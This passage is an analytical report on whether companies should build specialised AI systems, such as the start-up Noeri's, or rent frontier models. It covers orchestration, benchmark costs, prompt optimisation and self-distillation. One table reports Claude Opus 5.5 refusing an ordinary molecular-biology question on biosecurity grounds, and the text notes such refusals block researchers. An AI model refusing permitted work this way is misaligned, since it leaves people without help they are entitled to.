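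The sum depends on a rival being about as good, and on a contract that lets the wholesaler leave. Contracts are getting shorter. In Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026), executives said that 55% of their technology contracts had historically run for 25 to 36 months. Only 25% of respondents now reported that length, and 48% reported 13 to 24 months.

Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that the code around a model affects results more than the choice among current frontier models. If he is right, a company can own the part that makes the most difference. But Kus also said that engineers tailor this code to the model they started with, and that a new model may behave differently in it, so Box tests models and code in combination. Owning the code makes it easier to switch models, but switching still takes some work.

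Companies can also end up renting what surrounds the model. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, counts 162 companies that named a main platform for building and running agents in August. Of these, 53 chose OpenAI's, 39 Google's and 18 Anthropic's, so about two-thirds relied on a company that also sells them models. OpenAI was due to close three such services on 30 November 2026, one for storing instructions, one for running tests and one for assembling agents. It gave nearly six months' notice and explained how to move. Customers that kept their tests and instructions in their own files had much less to move.

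Noeri's product partly fits this middle position. It also works with closed models, so the wholesaler could use it only to improve its instructions, tools and choice of models, without ever training a model. This would make the wholesaler more independent only if it could take the instructions, tests and records to another product, and Noeri hasn't published terms on that. Otherwise, the wholesaler would depend less on the model supplier and more on Noeri.

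The position has limits. Falconer notes that hospitals, law firms and banks often can't send data to an outside service, so they need a model on their own computers or in their own cloud. Some tasks also need training because no instruction is enough. A company that has kept its data and tests can still train a model later and will have the examples ready.

### What companies actually do

The best-known figures on building and buying come from Menlo Ventures, which led Noeri's funding round and has also invested in Anthropic, the supplier that its surveys rank first. Its investments therefore benefit both from figures that favour closed models and from figures that show companies customising models.

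For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 people who make AI decisions at US companies in November 2025. Companies had bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made, up from 53% a year earlier, and built the rest. The report cites Bloomberg's finance model, BloombergGPT, and Walmart's retail model, Wallaby, as examples of the earlier confidence in building.

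This shift is weaker evidence against Noeri than it looks, because building an application is different from owning a model. A company that builds its own invoice agent on a rented model counts as a builder, and one that buys an application running on an open-weight model counts as a buyer. The Andreessen Horowitz survey, whose sponsor has a stake in a different supplier, also found companies moving towards bought applications for most uses.

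Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) has the newest figures on closed and open-weight models. In September, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed about 400 US decision-makers who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending. Open-weight models handled 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but received only 4% of spending. Their share of spending fell from 6%, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news report on the survey. Price explains almost all of the gap between usage and spending. Menlo puts the average price per million tokens (the word fragments in which suppliers measure text) at 13 cents for open-weight models and 70 cents for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens comes to about 4% of the money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 95% of what companies spent on access to models.

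Records of actual traffic don't rely on people's memories, but each covers only one company's customers. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from the data-platform company Databricks that show the open-weight share rising from 7.3% in July.

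| Source of the figures | Whose use | Date | Open-weight share of usage | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Large US companies | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks, in Blake | Its business customers | November 2026 | 30.9% | not given |
| Vercel, in Vaughan-Nichols | Developers using its gateway | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

The counts probably differ mainly because they cover different customers, not because some are wrong. Developers and start-ups adopt open-weight models sooner. *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025) found that 70% of the technical teams surveyed used them in some capacity. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported that they were still far from the norm in large companies in August 2026. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, told Kulp that clients kept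 raising the subject but that he didn't yet see use at scale. Surveys on this question need some caution, because 27% of respondents to VentureBeat's September survey couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

Using an open-weight model also doesn't mean training it further. The share of AI developers who train models further rose only from 6% to 10% in a year, according to another Chinese report on Menlo's survey, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Of those who do, 91% rely on outside partners. That is good for a company that wants to be such a partner, but it means very few companies so far train their own models without help.

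## Can small specialized systems match frontier models at lower cost?

Noeri's earliest evidence is Choi's statement that a small model beat GPT-5 on the work of a Stanford microbiology and immunology team. The press reports leave out the task, the scores and the costs, so readers can't tell how much better the small model did or whether GPT-5 had the same tools.

The reports also differ on how the system worked, although both seem to rest on the same Bloomberg interview. Dina writes only that the small AI learned to use other models. Wheatley specifies OpenAI's older models, and adds that Choi and Guestrin were surprised when fine-tuning made the small model outperform GPT-5. In Wheatley's version, cheaper models replaced GPT-5. Dina's wording leaves open the possibility that the system still called GPT-5, but only for the hard steps.

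GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model. *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 scored 12% on GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems in analysing genomic and biomedical data, and that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro scored 31.5%. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2.

### How an orchestrator learns to choose

The small model in Choi's account is an orchestrator. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) explains how to train one. Two of its 16 authors, Choi and Ximing Lu, are now at Noeri. But the work comes from Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong, Guestrin isn't an author, and the system calls GPT-5 as one of its tools. The paper is good evidence about the method, but there is no reason to assume it describes the Stanford system.

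Their orchestrator has 8 billion weights and started as Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. At each step it reads the *state*, which is the user's request and everything that has happened so far, including tool calls and their results. It then writes out its reasoning, picks a tool and fills in the details of the call. The tool may be a web search, a Python program, a model specialised in mathematics, or GPT-5. Each is presented to the orchestrator in the same format, with a name, a description and a list of inputs. A program runs the chosen tool and adds the result to the state, and this repeats until the task is finished or the orchestrator has used 50 turns.

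Su and colleagues first prompted existing models to do this job. GPT-5 passed most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. Neither model chose well, so the researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines correctness, cost and the user's preferences.

The model makes several attempts at each task. For each attempt, the training program draws up a list, M, of how often the model called each tool, whether it solved the task, and how much money and time it used (both with a minus sign). The program rescales each entry so that the lowest value in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A second list, P, contains a number from 0 to 1 for each entry, showing how much this user cares about it. A user worried about privacy, for example, might give a high number to searching local files. The reward is then

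R = M · P if the attempt solved the task, and R = 0 if it didn't,

where M · P means multiplying each entry by its importance and adding up the results. A cheap wrong answer therefore earns nothing. The program compares each reward with the others in its group by calculating an *advantage*, A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

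Here are four invented attempts at one task, for a user who gives correctness and money an importance of 1 each and ignores the rest:

| Attempt | Solved | Cost | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, then a check in Python | yes | 10¢ | 2.0 | +1.18 |
| Two medium-sized models | yes | 30¢ | 1.5 | +0.51 |
| GPT-5 at every step | yes | 50¢ | 1.0 | −0.17 |
| Small model alone | no | 10¢ | 0 | −1.52 |

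GPT-5 got the answer right, but training makes that attempt slightly less likely because other attempts in the group succeeded at lower cost. If only the GPT-5 attempt had solved the task, it would have earned the only reward, and the orchestrator would have learned to pay for GPT-5 on similar tasks.

Tasks with checkable answers are scarce, so Su and colleagues had a language model invent many of them in ten fields, along with the databases, tools and correct actions. They also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, which kept the orchestrator from memorising that a particular model was cheap. Training ran on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, few enough for a medium-sized company to rent. But even the training relied on a rented model, GPT-5, to judge whether the answers were right.

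### Where ToolOrchestra's gains come from

Su and colleagues tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many disciplines), FRAMES (factual questions that require reasoning) and τ²-Bench (tasks that an agent completes by calling functions). Costs are averages per question over the first two tests.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
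| Qwen3-8B with basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3¢ |
| Qwen3-8B with other models as tools, untrained | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5 with other models as tools | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ |
| The trained orchestrator | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ |

Access to stronger models raised Qwen3-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 4.7 to 30.6 before any additional training. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. So the small model's high score comes mostly from the models it can call, and training mainly taught it to call them at lower cost. On τ²-Bench, it used GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps.

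The lead over GPT-5 is much less certain than the cost saving. It is two to three points on each test, although Su and colleagues call the margin on FRAMES and τ²-Bench wide. OpenAI reported a score of 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which would put GPT-5 ahead, but Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce it.

The researchers also replaced the models that the orchestrator could call with ones not used in its training. It still did better than every other orchestrator they tried, at the lowest cost. But its score fell to 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam and 48.8 on τ²-Bench, and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. Losing GPT-5 as a tool must explain part of the fall, since the other orchestrators also did badly. A company that owned this orchestrator would face a similar change once OpenAI shuts GPT-5 down.

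### Noeri's first published results

A week after its launch, Noeri published its own scores on eight benchmarks from outside organisations, including Scale AI, ServiceNow, Zapier and OpenAI, in *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026). Outsiders can compare these scores more easily than the private measurements Noeri promises its customers, but the scores don't come from a customer's operations.

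For each benchmark, the improvement loop started from an open-weight model and changed the data, the model and the *harness*, meaning the instructions, tools and software around the model. The starting models were versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and, in one case, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The launch material did not identify them. The table gives each system's best score and the cost per task at that score.

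| Benchmark | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0%, $0.13 | 55.4%, $0.52 | 40.2%, $0.06 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4%, $0.02 | 35.8%, $0.39 | 22.0%, $0.04 |
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5%, $0.92 | 18.5%, $6.40 | 7.7%, $1.29 |
| AutomationBench (workflows) | 67.8%, $0.49 | 56.0%, $0.35 | 48.9%, $0.15 |
| HealthBench Professional (healthcare) | 66.1%, $0.02 | 59.2%, $0.07 | 61.0%, $0.01 |
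| DrugDiscoveryBench | 75.7%, $0.30 | 74.8%, $0.58 | 75.8%, $0.42 |
| LabBench2 (biology research) | 80.0%, $0.08 | 70.3%, $0.54 | 81.4%, $0.13 |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9%, $0.02 | 79.9%, $0.15 | 73.5%, $0.07 |

Noeri's systems lead by ten points or more on the first four benchmarks. The five-point lead in healthcare is less certain, because chance typically moves each of those scores by about two and a half points. On the last three, Noeri is level with the better rival at a lower price. Its best system for workflows costs more than Opus 5.5, but a cheaper version on DeepSeek scores 57.5% for about nine cents, roughly Opus's score at a quarter of the price.

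Guestrin complained that companies can only move along a curve of price against quality. Noeri's system is far above that curve in business operations but roughly on it in drug discovery. On the drug discovery tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol scores 58.0% at its low setting, which costs 5 cents a task, and 71.4% at its medium setting, which costs 18 cents. Noeri's cheaper system scores 64.3% at 11 cents, almost exactly on the line between those two points. Noeri's biggest measured gains so far are in office work, although its origin story is about a science laboratory.

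Noeri also reports PRBench scores for the unmodified open-weight models, which shows how much the loop added. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash already scored 48.7% for under two cents per task, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol. The loop raised that to 57.4% for about a third of a cent more, and to 66.0% for 13 cents. The win over GPT-6.2 Sol is therefore partly due to the choice of starting model, while the win over Opus 5.5 comes from the specialisation.

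Noeri says it chose Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol because most teams use them, but they aren't the strongest models for sale. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 frontier models on 45 AI research tasks and measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%, and Opus 5.5 closed 25 to 26%. Those differences are small, and they may be larger or smaller in law or accounting.

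The harness matters more to the case for owning. Noeri compares a model inside a harness built for the task with general models at their various effort settings, but a company that rents Opus 5.5 can also improve its own harness. Running the same loop around Opus 5.5 without training it would separate the value of a better harness from the value of trained weights. Without that test, a reader could take these results as support for owning everything except the model.

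### Other specialized systems

ATHENA-R1, an agent for choosing medical treatments, raises the same problem. Researchers at Harvard, Oxford and the Broad Institute gave 212 biomedical tools to a model with 8 billion weights, and it reportedly reasoned better than GPT-5 and a model with 671 billion weights. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, GPT-5 had the same tools but used them only about 1% of the time. The small model's advantage therefore lay in checking the evidence before it answered, but a rented model might gain much of that advantage from firmer instructions.

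The start-up Inherent reports that its 27-billion-parameter agent outperformed more recent rivals, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at replicating research papers (SnipVote, *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic*, 2026). Like Noeri, Inherent tested its own product.

Benchmarks can overstate small models' abilities in ways that are hard to detect from the score. PulseAugur's *Small LLMs match GPT-4o/GPT-5 on biomedical claim verification* reports that a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model, beat GPT-4o by up to 12% at checking biomedical claims. But the researchers also found a structural flaw in one dataset, SciFact, that inflates scores. Fine-tuning readily teaches a model to exploit such flaws, which are absent from real documents.

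Suppliers of frontier models can specialise too. OpenAI rents out GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reports that it used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on genomics work. OpenAI limits access to eligible organisations (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026), but they can use a specialised model without owning or training one. A small firm with an unusual kind of invoice can't expect OpenAI to build a model for it, so competition from suppliers will probably be strongest in large fields such as medicine and law.

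A general open-weight model may also be enough as it is. In September, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compared several models' research reports on a laboratory method for breaking open human cells in patient samples. The molecular biologist who had written the question graded the reports.

| Model | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | $0.05 |
| Kimi K3, at its highest effort | 85% | $0.99 |
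| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | refused on biosecurity grounds | about half of DeepSeek's |

One question and one grader provide very little evidence about quality. The refusal is more informative, because refusals can go unnoticed in a benchmark average. If a biologist's ordinary questions trigger a supplier's safeguards, even the best model will answer none of them.

### When the cheaper model costs more

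A price per task leaves out what happens when the model gets the task wrong. If c is the price per task, p the share of tasks the model completes correctly, and H the cost of a failure, then on average

total cost per task = c + (1 − p)H.

H includes the time someone spends noticing and correcting the failure, and any damage it does before then.

Ergo, a model that Amazon released with downloadable weights on 1 December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, The Rundown AI (2026) reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Suppose that Ergo costs $0.10 a task, Opus costs $1.00, and each failure costs H to fix. The average total cost per task is then $0.10 + 0.35H for Ergo and $1.00 + 0.15H for Opus. These are equal when H is $4.50, so Opus is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than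 that to fix. For an employee who costs $30 an hour, $4.50 is nine minutes' work, and few programmers could find and fix a bug that quickly.

In the invented invoice example, the finance manager's decision was close. At $30 an hour, a ten-minute correction costs $5. The version she approved costs 10 cents per invoice and fails on 3.2% of them, for an average of 26 cents including corrections. The one she rejected costs 4 cents and fails on 4.5%, for an average of 26.5 cents. If her clerks had needed nine minutes per correction, the rejected version would have cost less overall.

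The formula supports Noeri where its systems are more accurate as well as cheaper. If each failure on the Harvey LAB legal tasks costs $100 of a lawyer's time, Noeri's system costs about $60 a task in total and Opus 5.5 about $88. Only $5.48 of that difference comes from the model's price, and the other $22 comes from fewer failures. But Noeri's system still fails on six tasks in ten, so a lawyer has to read everything it produces.

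H is hard to estimate when nobody notices the failure, such as a wrong payment that no clerk checks. A company that counts only the corrections it makes will underestimate H and choose the cheap model too often.

Using both models may be better than choosing one. Ergo could try every coding task first, and Opus could take over the 35% that Ergo gets wrong. That would cost $0.10 + 0.35 × $1.00 = $0.45 a task, and at most 15% of tasks would still fail, because Opus fails on only 15% of all tasks. The pair beats Opus alone whatever a failure costs, as long as the company can detect Ergo's failures for less than 55 cents a task. Automatic tests make detection cheap for a lot of software, but checking a legal memo may cost nearly as much as writing it.

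### How long a price advantage lasts

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs fall faster. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At 13-fold a year, an owned system's tenfold price advantage lasts about 11 months unless that system gets cheaper too.

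The advantage shrinks well before it disappears. Suppose that Ergo stays at $0.10 with a 65% success rate, while the price of Opus's 85% falls at Epoch's rate:

| Months from now | Price of an 85% success rate | Failure cost above which the dearer model is cheaper overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $4.50 |
| 3 | $0.53 | $2.13 |
| 6 | $0.28 | $0.89 |
| 9 | $0.15 | $0.23 |
| 11 | under $0.10 | any |

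Falling prices for rented models also limit how much a company should spend on building its own. The invented wholesaler pays seven cents to have a rented model read an invoice, and a small model could do it for one cent. At 20,000 invoices a week and constant prices, the small model would save about $47,000 in nine months. If the rented price falls 13-fold a year, it reaches one cent in about nine months, and the small model saves only about $16,000 before then. The wholesaler would lose money if it spent more than that on the small model, even if the model read faint scans perfectly.

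These calculations somewhat understate the case for owning a system. A customer has to move to a newer model to get the lower price, which took most of the companies in VentureBeat's October survey weeks of engineering. Epoch's figure is also based on benchmark scores, and the price of handling one company's invoices well may fall more slowly.

### Newer base models and the open-weight lag

The best reply for Noeri is that an owned system gets cheaper to run as hardware and software improve. AIToolly's *Nvidia Blackwell Platform Achieves Up to 10x AI Inference Cost Reduction* (2026) reports an Nvidia analysis that found hosting firms had cut their cost per token by 4 to 10 times on Blackwell chips. Nvidia sells those chips. It also attributes part of the saving to the switch to open-weight models, so a company that already runs one would save less.

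A system can also make itself more efficient, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the market through this alone. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights designed teams of agents, ran them, judged the results and then trained on the best records. After two rounds, it achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per token of output on four public benchmarks. At Epoch's rate, the market improves that much in one to two months.

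Owners will therefore have to adopt newer base models, and they can choose only among those with open weights. The best of these are some months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models in early December. The gap varies by task. In August, Ornith (2026) reported that its largest open model was about level with Claude Opus 4.8 on two coding tests, scoring 86.1 against 85.0 and 56.0 against 59.0. By late September, Anthropic was already selling Opus 5.5.

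As models get cheaper, an owned system increasingly has to win on quality rather than price, because the price of the model matters less and failures matter more. If both models in the Ergo example became 13 times cheaper over a year and their success rates stayed the same, Ergo would still cost a tenth as much as Opus. But the difference would be only seven cents a task, and Opus would be the better choice if a failure cost more than 35 cents.

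Small specialized systems can match frontier models if specialising improves an open-weight model by more than it trails the frontier. In finance and law, DeepSeek's model started about 7 points behind Opus 5.5, and Noeri's loop added up to 17. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo would need to gain 20 points from specialisation to catch up.

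## Can a deployed system keep improving without getting worse?

A specialised system has to keep improving as rented models do, but each change can break something that used to work. An improvement loop can change a model's weights or the text and software around it, and Noeri's staff have published research on both.

### Rewriting instructions from written criticism

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, described a way to improve an AI system's instructions without touching its weights. Guestrin is one of the seven authors. The name refers to the *gradient*, the list of numbers that tells a training program how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. TextGrad uses sentences instead of numbers. One round goes like this:

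1. A model answers a few questions using the current instructions.
2. An evaluator, which can be a program or another model, scores the answers.
3. A stronger model reads each answer with its score and writes down what is wrong with it.
4. The stronger model then reads the instructions together with that criticism, and writes down how the instructions should change.
5. A further call to the model produces new instructions.
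6. The program tries them on a separate set of validation questions and keeps them only if the score rises.

In a system with several steps, the criticism passes from later steps back to earlier ones. Suppose an invoice agent books the wrong amount because an earlier step summarised the contract badly. The criticism of the booking leads to a criticism of the summary, which leads to new instructions for reading contracts.

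In the main test of instructions, GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4o criticised the answers. Twelve rounds with three examples each raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9% at counting objects, from 72.9% to 81.1% on school mathematics, and from 76.7% to 79.8% at sorting words. The new counting instructions were to list each item with its quantity and then add up the list. Anyone could have thought of this method, but the system produced it automatically. DSPy, a rival method that adds worked examples to the prompt, did just as well on mathematics and sorting but reached only 84.9% at counting.

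The criticism can be wrong, and TextGrad has no separate check on it. *TextualVerifier* (2025) added a check in which a model breaks the reasoning into steps, writes variants of them and takes a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.4%, with an average of about six extra model calls. The gain is small, perhaps because votes from the same model tend to repeat its mistakes.

A year later, a team that includes none of Noeri's named staff published a stronger successor, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). They observed that a program soon gets stuck if it always builds on its best version so far. GEPA therefore keeps a pool of versions, including any that does best on at least one validation task, unless another version makes it redundant. It picks one at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks, and runs it on a small batch. A model then reads the full record, including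 any error messages, and rewrites the instructions for one component. If the score on the batch rises, the new version joins the pool and is tested on the whole validation set.

On six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, the original instructions averaged 53.0%, TextGrad's 59.1% and GEPA's 65.2%. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.2% to 48.9% after 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA raised it to 54.9% after about 3,900. Reinforcement learning scored higher only on competition mathematics, at 38% to GEPA's 32%. So for many business tasks, a company might get most of the benefit without training a model.

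Instructions also work fairly well after a change of model. The ones GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points, more than TextGrad did when it optimized instructions for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. This supports owning everything except the model, since much of what the system has learned can move to the next model.

But some of the versions that these programs selected were worse than the original. On new tasks that tested instruction following, Qwen3-8B scored 36.9% at the start and 28.2% with a variant of GEPA that merges two good versions into one. The merged version had scored best on the validation tasks.

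### Why training on new work damages old abilities

A model's abilities share weights. The weights that help it read an invoice also help it write a polite letter or follow a format. Fine-tuning on invoices adjusts the weights to reduce errors on invoices without measuring the effect on letters, so the letters can get worse.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes this worse because it is *off-policy*, meaning that the model learns to imitate text it didn't write. Training has to raise the probability of wording the model would not have produced, which changes many weights for reasons that have little to do with the skill. In *on-policy* training, the model writes its own answers and learns from corrections to them, and several studies have found that it forgets less. Danqi Chen, who is now at Noeri, co-wrote one of them.

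In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary fine-tuning can harm a model's other skills. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights, on chemistry questions. Its chemistry score rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions about format, fell from 74.3% to 35.3%. A company that tested only the new skill could easily miss this drop. For example, its invoice agent might learn to read freight charges correctly but start returning them in a format the payment software can't read.

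### A model that teaches itself

Distillation normally trains a model to imitate a second, better model. In *self-distillation*, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task with a worked answer, while the student is given only the task. The student is trained to imitate the teacher until the model responds to the task alone as though it had also been given the worked answer.

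Shenfeld and colleagues train the student to minimise

L(θ) = E[ log pθ(y | x) − log p(y | x, c) ]

where

- x is the task and c is an expert's worked answer to it;
- y is an answer that the student writes after seeing only x;
- θ stands for the student's weights, which training changes;
- pθ(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to y;
- p(y | x, c) is the probability that the teacher gives to the same y after seeing c;
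- E is the average over many answers y.

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when student and teacher agree. If the student would write a certain answer 20% of the time and the teacher only 5%, the term for that answer is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the answer less likely.

The program makes the comparison one token at a time, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's recent weights. Training was unstable when the teacher copied the student at every step, and the student learned less when the teacher's weights stayed fixed from the start.

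A model trained this way forgets less because its teacher is the same model shown a worked answer, so teacher and student write in much the same way. On a task that involves choosing the right software tool, the model got 42% right by itself and 100% with a worked answer. Even with the answer, it diverged from the original model by only 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

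The table gives the scores for three skills. The average for old abilities covers six general tests, on which the original model scored 65.5%.

| New skill | Score before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Old abilities after it | Self-distillation | Old abilities after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

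Models learned more and forgot much less with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. Having the model practise general tasks again after ordinary fine-tuning brought its average after chemistry training back up only to 60.2%. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost each one as it started on the next with ordinary fine-tuning.

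Even so, the IFEval score was 66.8% after the chemistry training, down 7.5 points. The 64.5% average obscures this loss because gains elsewhere made up for most of it. Training on three skills in a row is also a short sequence compared with changing a system every week for years.

The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and it needs a model that is good at learning from an example in its prompt. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a three-billion-weight model, and its advantage grew with model size, which is a drawback for a company that wants to use the smallest model it can. The case for training is also weak when the goal is to teach a model facts. The researchers trained the model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, and it answered 89% of questions entirely correctly. A model that was just given the right article answered 91% correctly.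 A wholesaler whose contracts change every quarter would do better to let the agent look them up.

Jonas Hübotter is the only one of the paper's four authors on Noeri's founding team. The method assumes worked answers from experts, and a clerk who clicks "release" on an invoice doesn't provide one. The paper leaves noisy examples and user conversations to future research.

### Learning from an error message

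Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, came closer to what Noeri promises. Four of the eleven authors are now at the company: Hübotter, Thomas Kleine Buening, Andreas Krause and Guestrin himself. Here the teacher sees feedback on the student's own attempt, such as the error message from a program that crashed. If another attempt at the same task succeeded, the teacher can see that too. The loss is

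L(θ) = Σt KL( pθ(· | x, y<t) ‖ sg[ pθ(· | x, f, y<t) ] )

where t is a position in the student's answer, y<t is everything the student wrote before that position, and f is the feedback. The dot stands for every possible next token, KL is the same divergence as before, and Σt adds it up over all positions. The letters sg, for "stop gradient", mean that training treats the teacher as fixed. Without that, training could also shrink the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

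In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes code that includes n, and the feedback is that n shouldn't be included. The teacher then goes through the same code. Its probabilities are close to the student's at almost every position, so the loss at those positions is close to zero. They differ where the code adds one to n. To use invented figures, if the student gave "+" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, and the teacher gave them 0.3 and 0.7, the loss at that position would be 0.9 × log 3 + 0.1 × log(1/7), or about 0.79. Training therefore corrects the mistake and leaves the rest of the answer mostly unchanged.

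The usual alternative, GRPO, gives each attempt one score relative to the others in its group, much as ToolOrchestra did for its orchestrator. It penalizes every token in a failed attempt equally. If all the attempts in a group fail, the model learns nothing from them.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming problems. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with self-distillation, which needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. The average on other tests fell from 43.5% to 41.8% after GRPO and to 42.4% after self-distillation. General knowledge held up, but the creative writing score fell from 13.7% to 11.1%. Self-distillation also beat GRPO in seven of ten separate comparisons on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was right or wrong.

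In the programming experiment, the model seems to have trained on the same 131 problems used in the final test. Half of each problem's automatic checks were available during training, and the final score used all of them. The comparison with GRPO is fair because GRPO trained the same way, but the result doesn't show how the model would do on new problems.

The researchers also warn that a model may learn nothing from misleading feedback, and they leave long agent tasks for future work. Noeri sells agents, and a wholesaler's feedback will often be vaguer than a line number in a crash report. The method plausibly supports the claim that a customer's AI trains its own models, but the evidence so far comes from tasks with unusually good feedback.

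### How many tasks it takes to see a gain

All these methods propose changes, and someone or something has to decide which ones to keep. Scores vary by chance, which makes that decision harder. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks in the long run will score 84% on some batches of 100 tasks without having changed.

Suppose a new version really does raise success from 80% to 84%. A company wants no more than a 5% risk of accepting a version that is no better, and an 80% chance of recognising this one. The number of independent tasks it needs for each version is about

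n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.04² ≈ 1,140.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The bracketed term measures how much results vary from task to task, and 0.04 is the gain. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

The invented wholesaler processes 20,000 invoices a week, so it could collect 2,280 in a day. A law firm that reviews 50 contracts a month would need nearly four years to collect that many. The requirement that examples be independent is also strict, because 300 invoices from one supplier, all with the same layout, may give the company little more information than a handful would.

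Running both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between them. If a change fixes 6% of tasks and breaks 2%, the company needs about 310. The wholesaler's freight instruction fixed 30 of the 1,000 test invoices and broke two. If the change made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in eight million tests, so the finance manager was right to trust it.

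A loop also tests many changes, and useless ones can pass by chance. If it tests 20 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To reduce this to about 5%, the company would have to limit each useless change's chance of passing to 0.25%, which raises the number of tasks needed from 1,140 to about 2,450.

*Held-out tasks*, which the system never sees while it works out a change, are the usual protection against a system that has merely memorised its examples. They become less reliable the more they are reused. If the wholesaler's loop tests a hundred changes on the same 1,000 invoices and keeps those that score best, it gradually fits itself to those invoices even though it never trains on them. TextGrad compared versions on the same validation questions after each of its 12 rounds. Its reported gains come from separate test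 questions, but word sorting had only 100 of these, and chance typically moves a score on that many by about four points. The three-point gain in word sorting may therefore be luck, though the 14-point gain in counting almost certainly isn't. A company can avoid much of the problem of reuse by drawing new test cases from each week's work.

### What automatic safeguards catch

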